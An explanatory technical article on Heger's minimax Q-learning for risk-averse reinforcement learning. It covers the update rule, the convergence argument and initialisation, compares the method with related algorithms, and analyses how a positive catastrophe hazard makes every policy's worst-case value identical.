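# Minimax Q-learning and its conservatism in stochastic environments

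## What was worst-case reinforcement learning meant to fix?

Minimax Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that values each action by the worst return that could follow it, however unlikely. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Matthias Heger introduced the algorithm in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) under the name Q̂-learning ("Q-hat learning"), as a counterpart to ordinary Q-learning, which values actions by their average return. In a deterministic environment, where every action has exactly one result, the two values are equal. They differ when outcomes are random, because the worst-case value of an action does not depend on how probable the bad outcome is. If every action carries some chance of catastrophe, they can all have the same worst-case value.

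### States, returns and ordinary Q-learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice as a series of steps. At each step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of moving to each possible next state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. For example, a warehouse robot's state might be the square it stands on. The action "forward" might carry it to the next square with probability 0.95 and send it sliding into a shelf with probability 0.05. These two outcomes are the support of the action, meaning the set of outcomes with positive probability. If better tyres cut the chance of a slide to one in a million, the transition probabilities change but the support stays the same.

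A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once per step of delay:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value makes distant rewards count for little. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 5 give a return of 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55. Since chance affects the transitions, one policy can produce different returns on different runs. To compare policies, we usually score each one by its expected return, the probability-weighted average of its possible returns.

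Q-learning estimates that average from experience. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, define the Q value of an action in a state as the expected return from taking the action and then following a given policy. For the best policy, the values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over b of Q*(s′, b) ]

where s′ is the next state, b runs over the actions available there, and E denotes the average over everything chance might do. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

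The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot compute this average directly. Instead it keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After each step it forms a target from the reward it has just received and the best value the table lists for the next state, and then it moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

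The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the best next value is 20, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, and the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.

Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each state and action sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both learning-rate conditions and makes the estimate a plain average of all the targets so far. An outcome that occurs once in a thousand tries therefore gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and Heger objected to this weighting.

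### Heger's objection to the average

Heger wrote that the expected value is "not always reliable and can be treacherous" as a basis for decisions. He noted that decision theorists had long proposed alternatives, which most reinforcement learning researchers had ignored. The expected value describes an agent's average return over a great many runs, but it is a much weaker guide to any single run, and someone with only one robot, or one company to keep solvent, may get only one run.

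Heger illustrated the point with a three-state MDP, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces. The MDP has two policies, π and μ.

| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The term 2γ appears in every cell, so the discount factor does not affect the comparison. Ordinary Q-learning, if it converges, selects π because 311 is more than 310. But switching to μ lowers the average return by only 1 unit, about a third of one percent, and raises the worst return by 266 units. The average return of μ equals its minimum, so its return never varies.

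Many different gambles have an average payoff of 311 and a worst payoff of 44. Suppose, leaving aside the shared 2γ, that π has just two possible payoffs. If the payoff of 44 comes up once in a hundred runs, the other must be about 313.7, and the standard deviation of a single run is about 27. If it comes up in half of all runs, the other must be 578, and the standard deviation is about 267. The standard error of an average over n runs is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n, so the agent needs about 720 runs to bring the error down to the 1-unit advantage in the first case and about 71,000 in the second. Someone who will face the choice a million times has a good reason to take π, but the extra unit is a poor reason to risk losing 266 if they will face it only once.

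The example is a good argument for caution, but I think it is a weaker one for looking only at the worst outcome. Since μ carries no risk, almost any rule that penalizes risk will choose it. In the one-in-a-hundred version, the variance of π is about 720, so a rule that subtracts even 1/700 of the variance from the average already prefers μ. The rules give different answers when the bad payoff becomes very rare. If it occurs once in a billion runs, π pays about one unit more than μ in all the others, but a rule based on the worst return still rejects π.

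### The minimax criterion

Let Ω(π) stand for the set of trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, that can occur under policy π, and let R(ω) be the return along trajectory ω. The minimax criterion selects the policy that attains

max over π of [ min over ω in Ω(π) of R(ω) ]

The criterion scores each policy by its lowest possible return and selects the policy with the highest score. García and Fernández write the same definition with an expectation inside the minimum. The expectation has no effect when every transition has a fixed reward, as in Heger's example, because the trajectory then determines the return. Heger worked with costs instead of rewards, so his algorithm minimises the largest total discounted cost, which is the same criterion with the signs reversed.

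The criterion is pessimistic about chance but not about the agent, which chooses its own actions to make the lowest return as high as possible. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, make this visible by writing the value of a state one step at a time. For the ordinary criterion it is

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P gives the transition probabilities and the sum runs over next states. Heger's criterion replaces the sum with a minimum:

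V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min of V(s′) over all s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 ]

The worst-case formula still takes the maximum over actions, but it uses the probabilities only to determine which next states are possible, whereas the ordinary formula multiplies every term by them. Littman and Szepesvári write that an optimal policy avoids states where a bad outcome is possible even if it is not probable. In the warehouse, the robot's worst-case value for "forward" is the same with the old tyres as with the new ones.

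### Where the criterion sits among other notions of safety

García and Fernández divide the work on safe reinforcement learning into methods that change how the agent explores and methods that change what it optimises. Heger's algorithm belongs with the latter, which they sort into four groups of criteria:

- Worst-case criteria score a policy by its return in the worst scenario.
- Risk-sensitive criteria combine return and risk, with a parameter for how much the risk counts. The combination may be an exponential transformation of the return, or the average return minus a multiple of its variance or of the probability of reaching an error state.
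- Constrained criteria maximise the average return subject to limits, for instance a cap on its variance or a floor under some other measure of performance.
- The remaining group borrows measures from finance, such as value-at-risk.

The worst-case criterion appealed to researchers partly for practical reasons. García and Fernández point out that variance penalises unusually good returns as heavily as bad ones and can understate rare but severe losses. Researchers also had no obvious way to turn exponential utilities into a model-free algorithm, which learns values without first estimating the transition probabilities. Heger's criterion came with a model-free algorithm that stores the lowest target seen so far, whereas Q-learning stores an average.

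*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) called worst-case optimality "typically too restrictive". García and Fernández repeat the criticism, citing Gaskett's 2003 finding that the pessimism of Q̂-learning could do more harm than good. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists Heger's work among the early research but describes the constrained criterion as the prevalent approach of recent years.

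The worst-case group itself contains two quite different ideas, which García and Fernández separate by the source of the uncertainty. Heger's criterion deals with inherent uncertainty: the agent may face known odds, as with a fair die, and still not know how the next throw will land. Parameter uncertainty concerns the odds themselves, as with a die that somebody may have loaded. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) gives the practical motive for worrying about it, which is that a policy trained on a wrong or outdated transition model may perform poorly even when the model is only moderately off. Methods of this second kind, robust MDPs, specify an uncertainty set P of possible transition models and look for

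max over π of [ min over p in P of E(R | π, p) ]

This approach averages the payoffs under each possible model, then takes the lowest average. For the gamble that pays 44 once in a hundred runs and about 313.7 otherwise, suppose the true chance of the bad payoff could be anything from 0.5% to 5%. The worst model in that range gives an average of about 300. The worst outcome is 44, and it would be 44 for any range of probabilities above zero. So an agent can be very cautious about its model and still account for how likely a disaster is, which an agent that follows Heger's criterion cannot do.

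### Three algorithms with similar names

Heger's algorithm is easy to confuse with two others. All three put a minimum into Q-learning, but the minimum ranges over different things.

| Algorithm | The minimum ranges over | Chance in the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Q̂-learning, or minimax Q-learning | outcomes that chance can produce | only the worst outcome counts |
| Minimax-Q | actions of an opponent | averaged |
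| Maxmin Q-learning | several estimates of the same average | averaged |

Minimax-Q appeared in the same year and at the same conference as Q̂-learning. Littman designed it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and described it in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It stores a value for each combination of state, own action and opponent's action. In each state, the agent solves a small linear program to find the mixture of actions that does best against the most damaging reply. It mixes actions because an opponent can exploit a predictable player, as in rock, paper, scissors.

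Littman tested the method on a simplified game of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Policies from minimax-Q and from ordinary Q-learning all won about 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The two minimax-Q policies still won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games, and the two Q-learning policies won none. Assuming the worst made sense there because the challenger was trained to find the most damaging reply. Random transitions in an MDP are not chosen to harm the agent. Littman notes that a game in which the opponent has only one action is just an MDP. In that case, the minimum in minimax-Q is taken over a single action, so the algorithm reduces to ordinary Q-learning, which averages over random outcomes.

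Maxmin Q-learning addresses a statistical error. The ordinary target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, therefore keep N separate estimates Q¹, …, Qᴺ and use the target

r + γ · max over b of [ min over i of Qⁱ(s′, b) ]

With a single estimate (N = 1), this is Q-learning. In the simplest case, all M next actions have the same true value and the errors are uniform between −τ and τ. The expected bias of the target is then γτ(M − 1)/(M + 1) for N = 1, or about 0.78γτ with eight actions, and it falls towards −γτ as N grows. N is meant to be set between these extremes, where the bias is close to zero.

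Lan and colleagues also found that underestimating values can hurt learning. In a small test problem where the noisy branch was the better one, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning, another correction for overestimation, underestimated so much that it settled on an inferior policy. More data reduces the estimation errors that maxmin Q-learning's pessimism addresses, but it doesn't close the gap between a worst-case value and an average, which is a property of the environment.

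## How does minimax Q-learning compute its values?

Minimax Q-learning keeps a table with one entry Q̂(s, a) for each state and action, as ordinary Q-learning does. It also builds its target in the same way, from the reward r and the best entry for the next state s′. The difference lies in what happens to the target. Ordinary Q-learning moves the old entry part of the way towards it, while minimax Q-learning adopts the target if it is lower than the old entry and otherwise ignores it:

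Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max over b of Q̂(s′, b) )

Each entry is therefore the lowest target so far, or the starting value if no target has been lower. The rule has no learning rate because it never averages targets. A low target has the same effect whether it occurs once or many times.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent makes a single choice and the task then ends. The action "short" yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The action "long" always yields 4. There is no next state, so the target is just the payoff. Both entries start at 10, the highest possible payoff. The table below shows one possible run. Its last column gives the plain average of the payoffs from "short", which ordinary Q-learning computes with a learning rate of 1/n.

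| Try | Action | Payoff | Q̂(short) | Q̂(long) | Average for short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 10 | 10 | |
| 1 | short | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | long | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | short | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | short | −20 | −20 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | short | 10 | −20 | 4 | 2.5 |

Minimax Q-learning records the −20 from the fourth try in its table, and no later payoff can remove it. The entries settle at −20 for "short" and 4 for "long", so the agent prefers "long". Ordinary Q-learning's average for "short" recovers to 2.5 on the next try and approaches 7 in the long run, so it ends up preferring "short".

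If the chance of the bad payoff drops from 0.1 to one in a million, the expected value of "short" rises to 9.99997. Q̂ still settles at −20 and 4, though the agent will probably wait much longer for its first −20.

Until the agent receives its first −20, the entry for "short" is 10, which is higher than even the action's average value. García and Fernández describe the Q̂ value as "essentially a lower bound on value". This is true of the final values, since no return can be lower than the worst one. But the entries approach them from above during learning, so an agent that has not yet experienced the bad outcome overestimates the action.

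In a longer task, low values spread back to earlier states only when the agent cannot avoid them. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an earlier state has two actions: "enter" gives a reward of 0 and leads to the choice between "short" and "long", and "leave" gives a reward of 3 and ends the task. If the agent enters while both later entries are still 10, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the entry for "enter" falls to 9. After the run in the table, the best later entry is 4, so the next visit lowers the entry for "enter" to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, where it stays. The −20 does not affect this entry, because the target takes the maximum over the later actions and the agent can choose "long". Since 3.6 is more than 3, the agent enters. The ordinary value of "enter" is higher, 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, because it is based on choosing "short".

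### Rewards and costs

Heger stated the algorithm in costs. To translate it, let c = −r be the cost of a step and Ĉ = −Q̂ the stored estimate. Each minimum then becomes a maximum and each maximum a minimum:

Ĉ(s, a) ← max( Ĉ(s, a), c + γ · min over b of Ĉ(s′, b) )

| | Reward form | Cost form |
|---|---|---|
| Table keeps | lowest target so far | highest target so far |
| Agent's next action | maximum | minimum |
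| Safe starting value | at or above the true value | at or below the true value |
| Direction of change | only down | only up |

In costs, "short" settles at 20 and "long" at −4, and the agent picks the smaller number, which is again "long".

Papers mix the reward and cost conventions, so it helps to check which one a formula uses. *SQT* (Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a different algorithm, describes Heger's criterion in terms of rewards but prints the update in cost form, with r standing for a cost. It labels the inner minimum "pessimistic", but with costs that minimum is the agent's choice of its lowest-cost next action, and the pessimism is in the outer maximum. A programmer who took r for a reward would get an algorithm that stores the best payoff of each action, 10 for "short" and 4 for "long", and chooses the gamble because of its good outcome.

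Soffair and colleagues also write that β-pessimistic Q-learning, which Gaskett proposed in 2003, matches Heger's algorithm when its parameter β equals 1. But in their formula, setting β to 1 makes the target use the lowest value among the agent's own next actions, and the rule still averages over chance outcomes. The one-step choice above has no next actions, so this rule would value "short" at 7, whereas Heger's algorithm values it at −20.

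A hat over Q does not reliably indicate minimax values. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) uses Q̂* for an estimate of the ordinary optimal values.

### The fixed point

If learning succeeds, the table reaches values that no further update can change. These values, written Q̂* here for Heger's criterion, satisfy

Q̂*(s, a) = min over s′ in the support of (s, a) of [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max over b of Q̂*(s′, b) ]

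where r(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a. If the reward is itself random, the minimum covers every possible combination of reward and next state.

To see that the equation has exactly one solution, treat its right-hand side as an operator H that turns any table Q into a new table HQ. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d. For any next state, their maxima over b also differ by at most d: if the best entry in one table is x, the entry for the same action in the other is at least x − d, and the argument works in both directions. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd, and adding the same reward to both sides leaves it unchanged. Taking the minimum over successors cannot enlarge it, for the same reason as with the maximum. So

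‖HQ − HQ′‖ ≤ γ · ‖Q − Q′‖

where ‖·‖ stands for the largest absolute entry. An operator with this property is a γ-contraction. When γ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single solution, and repeated application of H approaches it from any starting table. With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 100, for example, 44 rounds bring the error below 1.

The argument relies on few properties of the minimum, so Littman and Szepesvári were able to generalise it. In their generalized MDPs, one operator summarises the values of the possible next states and another summarises the values of the available actions. Each operator can be any non-expansion, meaning that it never enlarges the difference between two sets of values. Averages, minimums and maximums are all non-expansions, so the theory covers ordinary MDPs, Heger's criterion and Littman's two-player games. As long as γ is below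 1, each of these models has a unique optimal value function, and one convergence proof covers them all.

### Why the learned table reaches it

An agent could apply H directly if it knew the support of every action. A learning agent observes only one successor at a time, so H being a contraction is not enough to establish what values its table will reach. The rest of the argument depends on the table's initial values.

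If every entry starts at or above Q̂*, no entry can ever fall below it. Each target combines the reward for one successor with current entries that are still at or above Q̂*, so the target is at least r + γ · max over b of Q̂*(s′, b). That value is at least the minimum over all successors, which is Q̂*(s, a). The update sets the entry to the lower of its old value and the target, and neither is below Q̂*(s, a).

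So the entries can only fall, and they have a floor, which means that each of them approaches some limit. Call the table of limits L. If the agent keeps meeting the successor s′ after taking a in s, then L(s, a) cannot be higher than r + γ · max over b of L(s′, b), because the updates would have pulled it down. If this holds for every successor in the support of every pair, then L ≤ HL in every entry. The operator H preserves order, in the sense that raising entries in its input never lowers its output. Applying it repeatedly therefore gives

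L ≤ HL ≤ H²L ≤ …

and this sequence converges to Q̂*. L is thus no higher than Q̂*, and since it is no lower either, the two are equal.

This also explains why the algorithm can safely keep old targets. An old target may have used estimates for the next state that are now badly out of date. But those estimates could only be too high, so the target was too high and a later one will be lower. Ordinary Q-learning has no guarantee that its errors all go in one direction, and it relies on its learning rate to gradually remove old ones.

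In practice, a worst-case learner can fail by not meeting the condition about successors. If the agent tries "short" many times and never sees −20, the entry stays at 10, which would be the correct worst-case value if −20 were impossible. In theory, the condition adds nothing to what Watkins and Dayan require, since an agent that tries an action infinitely often will, with probability 1, meet each of its possible successors infinitely often. In any finite run, however, the agent can try every action and still miss some of the possible outcomes.

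An agent can learn a good policy without learning the whole table. Suppose it always takes the action with the highest entry and never explores on purpose. Once it has seen the −20, it drops "short" for good, and it loses nothing by this because an entry is never below the action's true worst-case value. If the entries of the other actions later fall below that of a neglected action, the agent will return to it. The actions the agent keeps taking are therefore optimal under the worst-case criterion in the states it keeps visiting, even though other parts of the table may remain far too high.

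### Choosing the starting values

If no reward exceeds r_max, no discounted return can exceed r_max + γ·r_max + γ²·r_max + … = r_max / (1 − γ). Setting every initial value in the table to this bound always satisfies the condition. With rewards of at most 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 100. In a task that ends after one step, initial values equal to the highest payoff are high enough, and starting the example's table at 100 instead of 10 would give the same final values. Littman and Szepesvári also require optimistic initial values for Q̂-learning.

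An entry that starts below its true value never recovers, because updates can only lower it. Suppose the entry for "long" begins at 0. The action gives a reward of 4 every time, but the update keeps the lower of 0 and 4, so the entry stays at 0. The error then spreads to the entry for "enter". After the agent has seen the −20, the best later entry is 0, so the entry for "enter" falls to 0.9 × 0 = 0. The agent now takes the 3 for leaving, although it could have secured 3.6 by entering and choosing "long". If all entries begin at −25, none of them ever changes, and the agent never learns to tell its actions apart.

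Ordinary Q-learning corrects bad initial values. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, each visit in the one-step task removes a tenth of the remaining initial error, and with a rate of 1/n the first visit removes all of it. Programmers often fill a Q-table with zeros for convenience. In Heger's cost form, zeros are valid initial values whenever costs are non-negative, because the total cost can't be less than zero. They remain valid if a programmer converts the same task to rewards by changing signs. But in a task with positive rewards, like the one above, zeros can be invalid because they can lie below the true values.

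Because entries can only decrease, errors and outdated values also persist. If a faulty sensor once reports a payoff of −200, the entry drops to −200 and stays there. If an engineer repairs the route so that "short" always yields 10, the old −20 remains in the table until somebody resets it. Heger's convergence argument assumes correct observations and an unchanging environment. Watkins and Dayan assume the same for ordinary Q-learning, but it can recover when these assumptions are violated because it keeps an average instead of a running minimum.

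### The equivalent deterministic problem

Game theorists call the imaginary player who decides chance events "nature". Minimax Q-learning solves the game in which nature sees the agent's action and always picks the possible next state worst for the agent.

The equivalence is exact. Suppose we keep, for each state and action, one successor that attains the minimum in the equation for Q̂*, and delete the others. In the example, this leaves "short" with the single result −20. Every action in the reduced problem has one result, so there is nothing to average, and Q̂* satisfies the ordinary optimality equation for that problem. That equation also has only one solution, so Q̂* is what ordinary Q-learning would learn in the reduced problem. The reduction helps explain the values but isn't a shortcut for computing them, because finding an action's worst successor usually requires knowing the values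 of the states that might follow.

The agent gains nothing by choosing its actions at random, because nature moves second and its move can depend on the action the agent has taken. In Littman's soccer game, unpredictability helped because both players moved at once. Here, tossing a coin between "short" and "long" would only make −20 possible on every run.

When each action has only one successor and a fixed reward, the worst-case values equal the ordinary ones, and Q-learning and minimax Q-learning can be made to agree at every update. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a deterministic system has no uncertainty to average out, so Q-learning can use a learning rate of 1, which replaces the old entry with the new target. They prove, for problems in which the agent minimises the total cost of reaching a goal, that this version reaches the exact optimal values after finitely many updates,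 provided that the agent keeps visiting every state and action. If all entries start at r_max / (1 − γ), each target in a deterministic problem is at most as high as the entry it would replace, so overwriting the entry gives the same result as taking the minimum of the entry and the target.

If the initial values are too low, the two rules give different results, because overwriting corrects the error while taking the minimum keeps it. Overwriting doesn't work in a random environment, because the entry for "short" would keep switching between 10 and −20.

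Georgiev and colleagues also measured how much the visiting requirement matters. They ran the overwriting version 100 times on each of several grid mazes, for 1,000 episodes of up to 3,000 steps. In one maze, the purely greedy agent found the optimal cost from its starting square in about 0.17 seconds on average, but it didn't get the values of all squares right in any of the 100 runs. When the agent explored on 90% of its steps, it got them all right in every run. An algorithm that first mapped the maze and then applied Dijkstra's shortest-path method to the map was about 250 times faster than the exploring agent.

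The comparison suggests another way to compute Heger's values. An agent could record which successors and rewards follow each action in each state, then use the record to apply H repeatedly until the values stop changing. It would need only a complete list of possible outcomes, not accurate probabilities, which are usually the hardest part of a model to learn. One visit to each state-action pair completes the list in a deterministic maze, but in a random environment the agent must continue until it has seen even the rarest outcome.

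### When the table is only approximate

All of this assumes a separate entry for every state and action. Large problems have too many states for that, so the agent has to approximate the values, for example with a neural network, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies. In practice, it then matters how much performance the agent loses by acting on imperfect values. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended earlier work on this loss, which covered expected values, to worst-case values and gave new results for expected values.

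The basic bound is easy to derive. Suppose every entry of an approximate table Q̃ is within ε of Q̂*. In some state the agent picks the action ã that looks best in Q̃, although a* is truly the best. Then

Q̂*(s, ã) ≥ Q̃(s, ã) − ε ≥ Q̃(s, a*) − ε ≥ Q̂*(s, a*) − 2ε

so a single choice costs at most 2ε. The agent can repeat the mistake at every later step, with each loss discounted by a further factor of γ, and the total is at most

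2ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε / (1 − γ)

*Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of course notes adapted from Singh and Yee (1994), derives the bound on the loss for the expected-value case from the same elements. In that case, the loss at the next step is averaged over next states. Heger's criterion replaces the average with a minimum. The same bound holds because taking a minimum, like averaging, cannot increase the difference between two sets of values.

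With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.5, the agent's guaranteed return could be as much as 10 below the best possible guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the gap could be as much as 100, so small errors can matter a lot in long tasks. The bound is half as large for an ordinary Q̂ table whose values are still falling from a valid start, because all its errors have the same sign and a wrong choice therefore loses at most ε per step. This smaller bound isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because an update meant for one state can push the value of another below its true level.

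State aggregation is a simpler form of approximation in which several states share one entry for each action. *Minimax-based reinforcement learning with state aggregation* (Jiang, Wu and Cybenko, 1998) gives a convergence theory for Q̂-learning with shared entries when the agent learns as it acts, and some empirical results. If the update stays the same, a shared entry keeps the lowest target from any state in the group. The minimum in the fixed-point equation then covers all the states in the group and all their successors. The resulting value can be lower than the true worst-case value of a state in the group, but never higher.

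Suppose ten squares of a warehouse floor share one Q̂ entry for "forward". On nine of them the payoff is always 4, and on the tenth the action is the gamble, whose payoff is 10 or −20 and averages 7. If the robot visits the squares equally often, the average payoff is (9 × 4 + 7) / 10 = 4.3. The shared entry is −20, although that payoff is possible on only one square and occurs in 1% of all tries.

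## Why does a small chance of catastrophe make every policy look equally bad?

When every action carries some chance of the same disaster, all actions have the same worst-case value, so the agent can't use these values to choose between them. This happens even when every state and action has its own, perfectly accurate table entry. It can lose much more information than in the warehouse example, where one risky square lowered the value of nine safe ones because all ten shared an entry.

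### The result and its proof

A catastrophe here is an outcome that ends the task at once with a payoff of −M, where M is a positive number. The hazard of an action is the probability that it causes a catastrophe on a single step. For now, the payoff of −M replaces the reward that the agent would otherwise have received on that step. The result needs two assumptions:

- Every action in every state has a hazard above zero.
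- Every ordinary reward is at least −(1 − γ)M.

If both hold, every policy has a worst-case return of exactly −M from every state, whatever the hazards are.

To prove this, we first show that every policy's worst-case return is at most −M. Whatever action a policy takes first, a catastrophe has a nonzero probability, and if it happens the return is −M.

We then show that no return can be lower. Suppose the agent survives k steps and meets a catastrophe on the next one. Its first k rewards are each at least −(1 − γ)M, so together they contribute at least

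−(1 − γ)M · (1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵏ)M

The catastrophe comes after k steps and contributes −γᵏM. The ordinary rewards before it contribute at least −(1 − γᵏ)M, so the total is at least −(1 − γᵏ)M − γᵏM = −M. If the agent never meets a catastrophe, the discounted sum of the ordinary rewards is also at least −M.

The proof holds for any policy, including one that chooses at random or depends on the whole history. The hazards only need to be positive. They can differ between actions and states, and some can equal 1.

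The fixed-point equation for Q̂* gives the same answer. If every next state is worth −M, an action with ordinary reward r has the value

min( −M, r − γM )

and this is −M whenever r is at least −(1 − γ)M. Since the equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, there are no other values for a learner to find. The tie therefore comes from Heger's criterion and would remain if the agent used a different algorithm to compute the values. Even an agent that knew every hazard to ten decimal places would compute −M for every action.

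The second assumption ensures that a catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. A loss of (1 − γ)M on every step adds up to M over an infinite run, after discounting. With γ = 0.9 and M = 100, the limit is a loss of 10 a step, and anything larger could make survival worse than an immediate catastrophe. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 a step, another loses 12, and both have a hazard. The first is worth −100. The second is worth −12 + 0.9 × (−100) = −102, because the worst case is to survive this step and meet the catastrophe on the next. The agent can tell these two actions apart, but their hazards still have no effect on the comparison.

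Part of the first assumption is that all catastrophes have the same payoff. If their payoffs differ, the agent prefers the action with the less severe catastrophe, however likely that catastrophe is. For example, it prefers an action with a one-in-two chance of a payoff of −100 to an action with a one-in-a-million chance of −101.

### Two policies with the same score

Take γ = 0.9 and M = 100 again. Policy A earns 10 a step with a hazard of 0.000001, and policy B earns 1 a step with a hazard of 0.01. A policy that earns r a step with hazard p has an expected value V that satisfies

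V = (1 − p)(r + γV) − pM

which gives

V = [ (1 − p)r − pM ] / [ 1 − γ(1 − p) ]

For A this is 9.99989 / 0.1000009, or about 100.0. For B it is −0.01 / 0.109, or about −0.09. The table also includes a third policy, which deliberately causes the catastrophe on its first step.

| Policy | Reward per step | Hazard | Expected value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.000001 | 100.0 | −100 |
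| B | 1 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −100 |
| Deliberate catastrophe | none | 1 | −100 | −100 |

Policy A yields ten times the reward of B and is ten thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe on each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.01% under A and about 63% under B. A is better on both reward and risk, so no reasonable trade-off between them would favour B. Yet the worst-case criterion gives A, B and the third policy the same score.

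Heger's criterion can't rank policy A above policy B, because it depends only on whether a catastrophe is possible, not on how likely it is. Even someone who cared only about avoiding the catastrophe would choose A, since A makes it much less likely. This problem is therefore different from the usual complaint about excessive caution.

Changing the numbers doesn't break the tie. Raising A's reward to a million a step or lowering its hazard to one in a trillion leaves its worst-case value at −100. A larger penalty M lowers every worst-case score equally. With M = 1,000, all three policies score −1,000, while the expected values of A and B are about 100.0 and −82.7. Raising the penalty to make the agent more careful therefore gives an ordinary Q-learner a stronger reason to avoid B, but a worst-case learner still has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

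### What a greedy agent does with a tie

A greedy agent picks the action with the highest value in its table. When all the entries are −100, every action qualifies, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Many programs take the first maximum they find. With such a program, the agent follows A and earns about 100.0 on average if the programmer listed A first, but averages −0.09 if the programmer listed B first. Neither program contains an error, and both agents are optimal by the worst-case criterion.

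Another common rule is to choose among tied actions at random. If the agent picks A or B with equal probability on every step, its average hazard per step is about 0.005, roughly 5,000 times A's, and its expected value is about 47.8. This is much better than following B, but the agent gains nothing from the extra hazard.

Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy's expected total cost its performance and its worst-case total cost its robustness. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures, and a policy is efficient if no other policy dominates it. Here A dominates both B and the coin toss, since all three are equally robust and A has the best performance. Coraluppi and Marcus show that only one minimax-optimal policy is efficient, the one with the lowest expected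 cost, if we count policies with identical scores on both measures as one.

In most problems, the worst-case criterion narrows the choice to a small fraction of the policies. In the tie it rules out none of them, so the agent still has the whole problem to solve. The table of worst-case values can't help it choose, because the table doesn't record how often each outcome occurred. To find A, the agent needs information about probabilities, such as the averages in an ordinary Q-table. Several other criteria would use that information to break the tie.

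Approximation errors can also settle the choice between A and B. Suppose a neural network estimates the worst-case value of A at −100.1 and that of B at −99.9. Both estimates are within 0.1 of the true value, but the greedy agent now consistently follows B. The earlier bound, 2ε / (1 − γ), limits the loss in worst-case value to 2 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 2. The actual loss is zero, because every policy has the same worst-case value. The bound therefore holds, but it doesn't limit the loss in expected value, which is about 100 here.

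An agent could also treat the tie as a reason to ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this when it is unsure which model of the world is correct. The agent takes a set of its most probable models, scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and looks for the policy with the highest score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the best policy scores 0, every policy does. The scores then give the agent no basis for choosing, and it lets a mentor choose instead, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

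The rule works well in Cohen and Hutter's setting because the tie eventually ends. They assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum, and they prove that the zero score then occurs only finitely often, with probability 1. Their agent learns that the models that predict zero reward are wrong. In the A/B example, the catastrophe is a real possibility, so experience will never remove it from the support. An agent with accurate worst-case values that asked its mentor for help whenever its best value was −M would ask on every step for as long as it survived.

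### If the agent keeps the reward for the step

The proof assumed that a catastrophe replaces the reward for the step. Suppose instead that the agent receives both, as a courier might be paid for a trip on which the van is wrecked. If the other assumptions stay the same, the worst-case value of an action becomes

Q̂*(s, a) = r(s, a) − M

Policy A now has a worst-case value of 10 − 100 = −90, and B has 1 − 100 = −99. This breaks the tie, and the agent correctly chooses A, but only because A gives a higher reward on the next step. The hazards still don't affect its choice. If we add an action with a reward of 10.01 and a hazard of one half, its worst-case value is −89.99, so the agent prefers it to A for an extra 0.01 of reward. If the agent takes the new action on every step, the expected value is about −72.7, while A's is still about 100.0.

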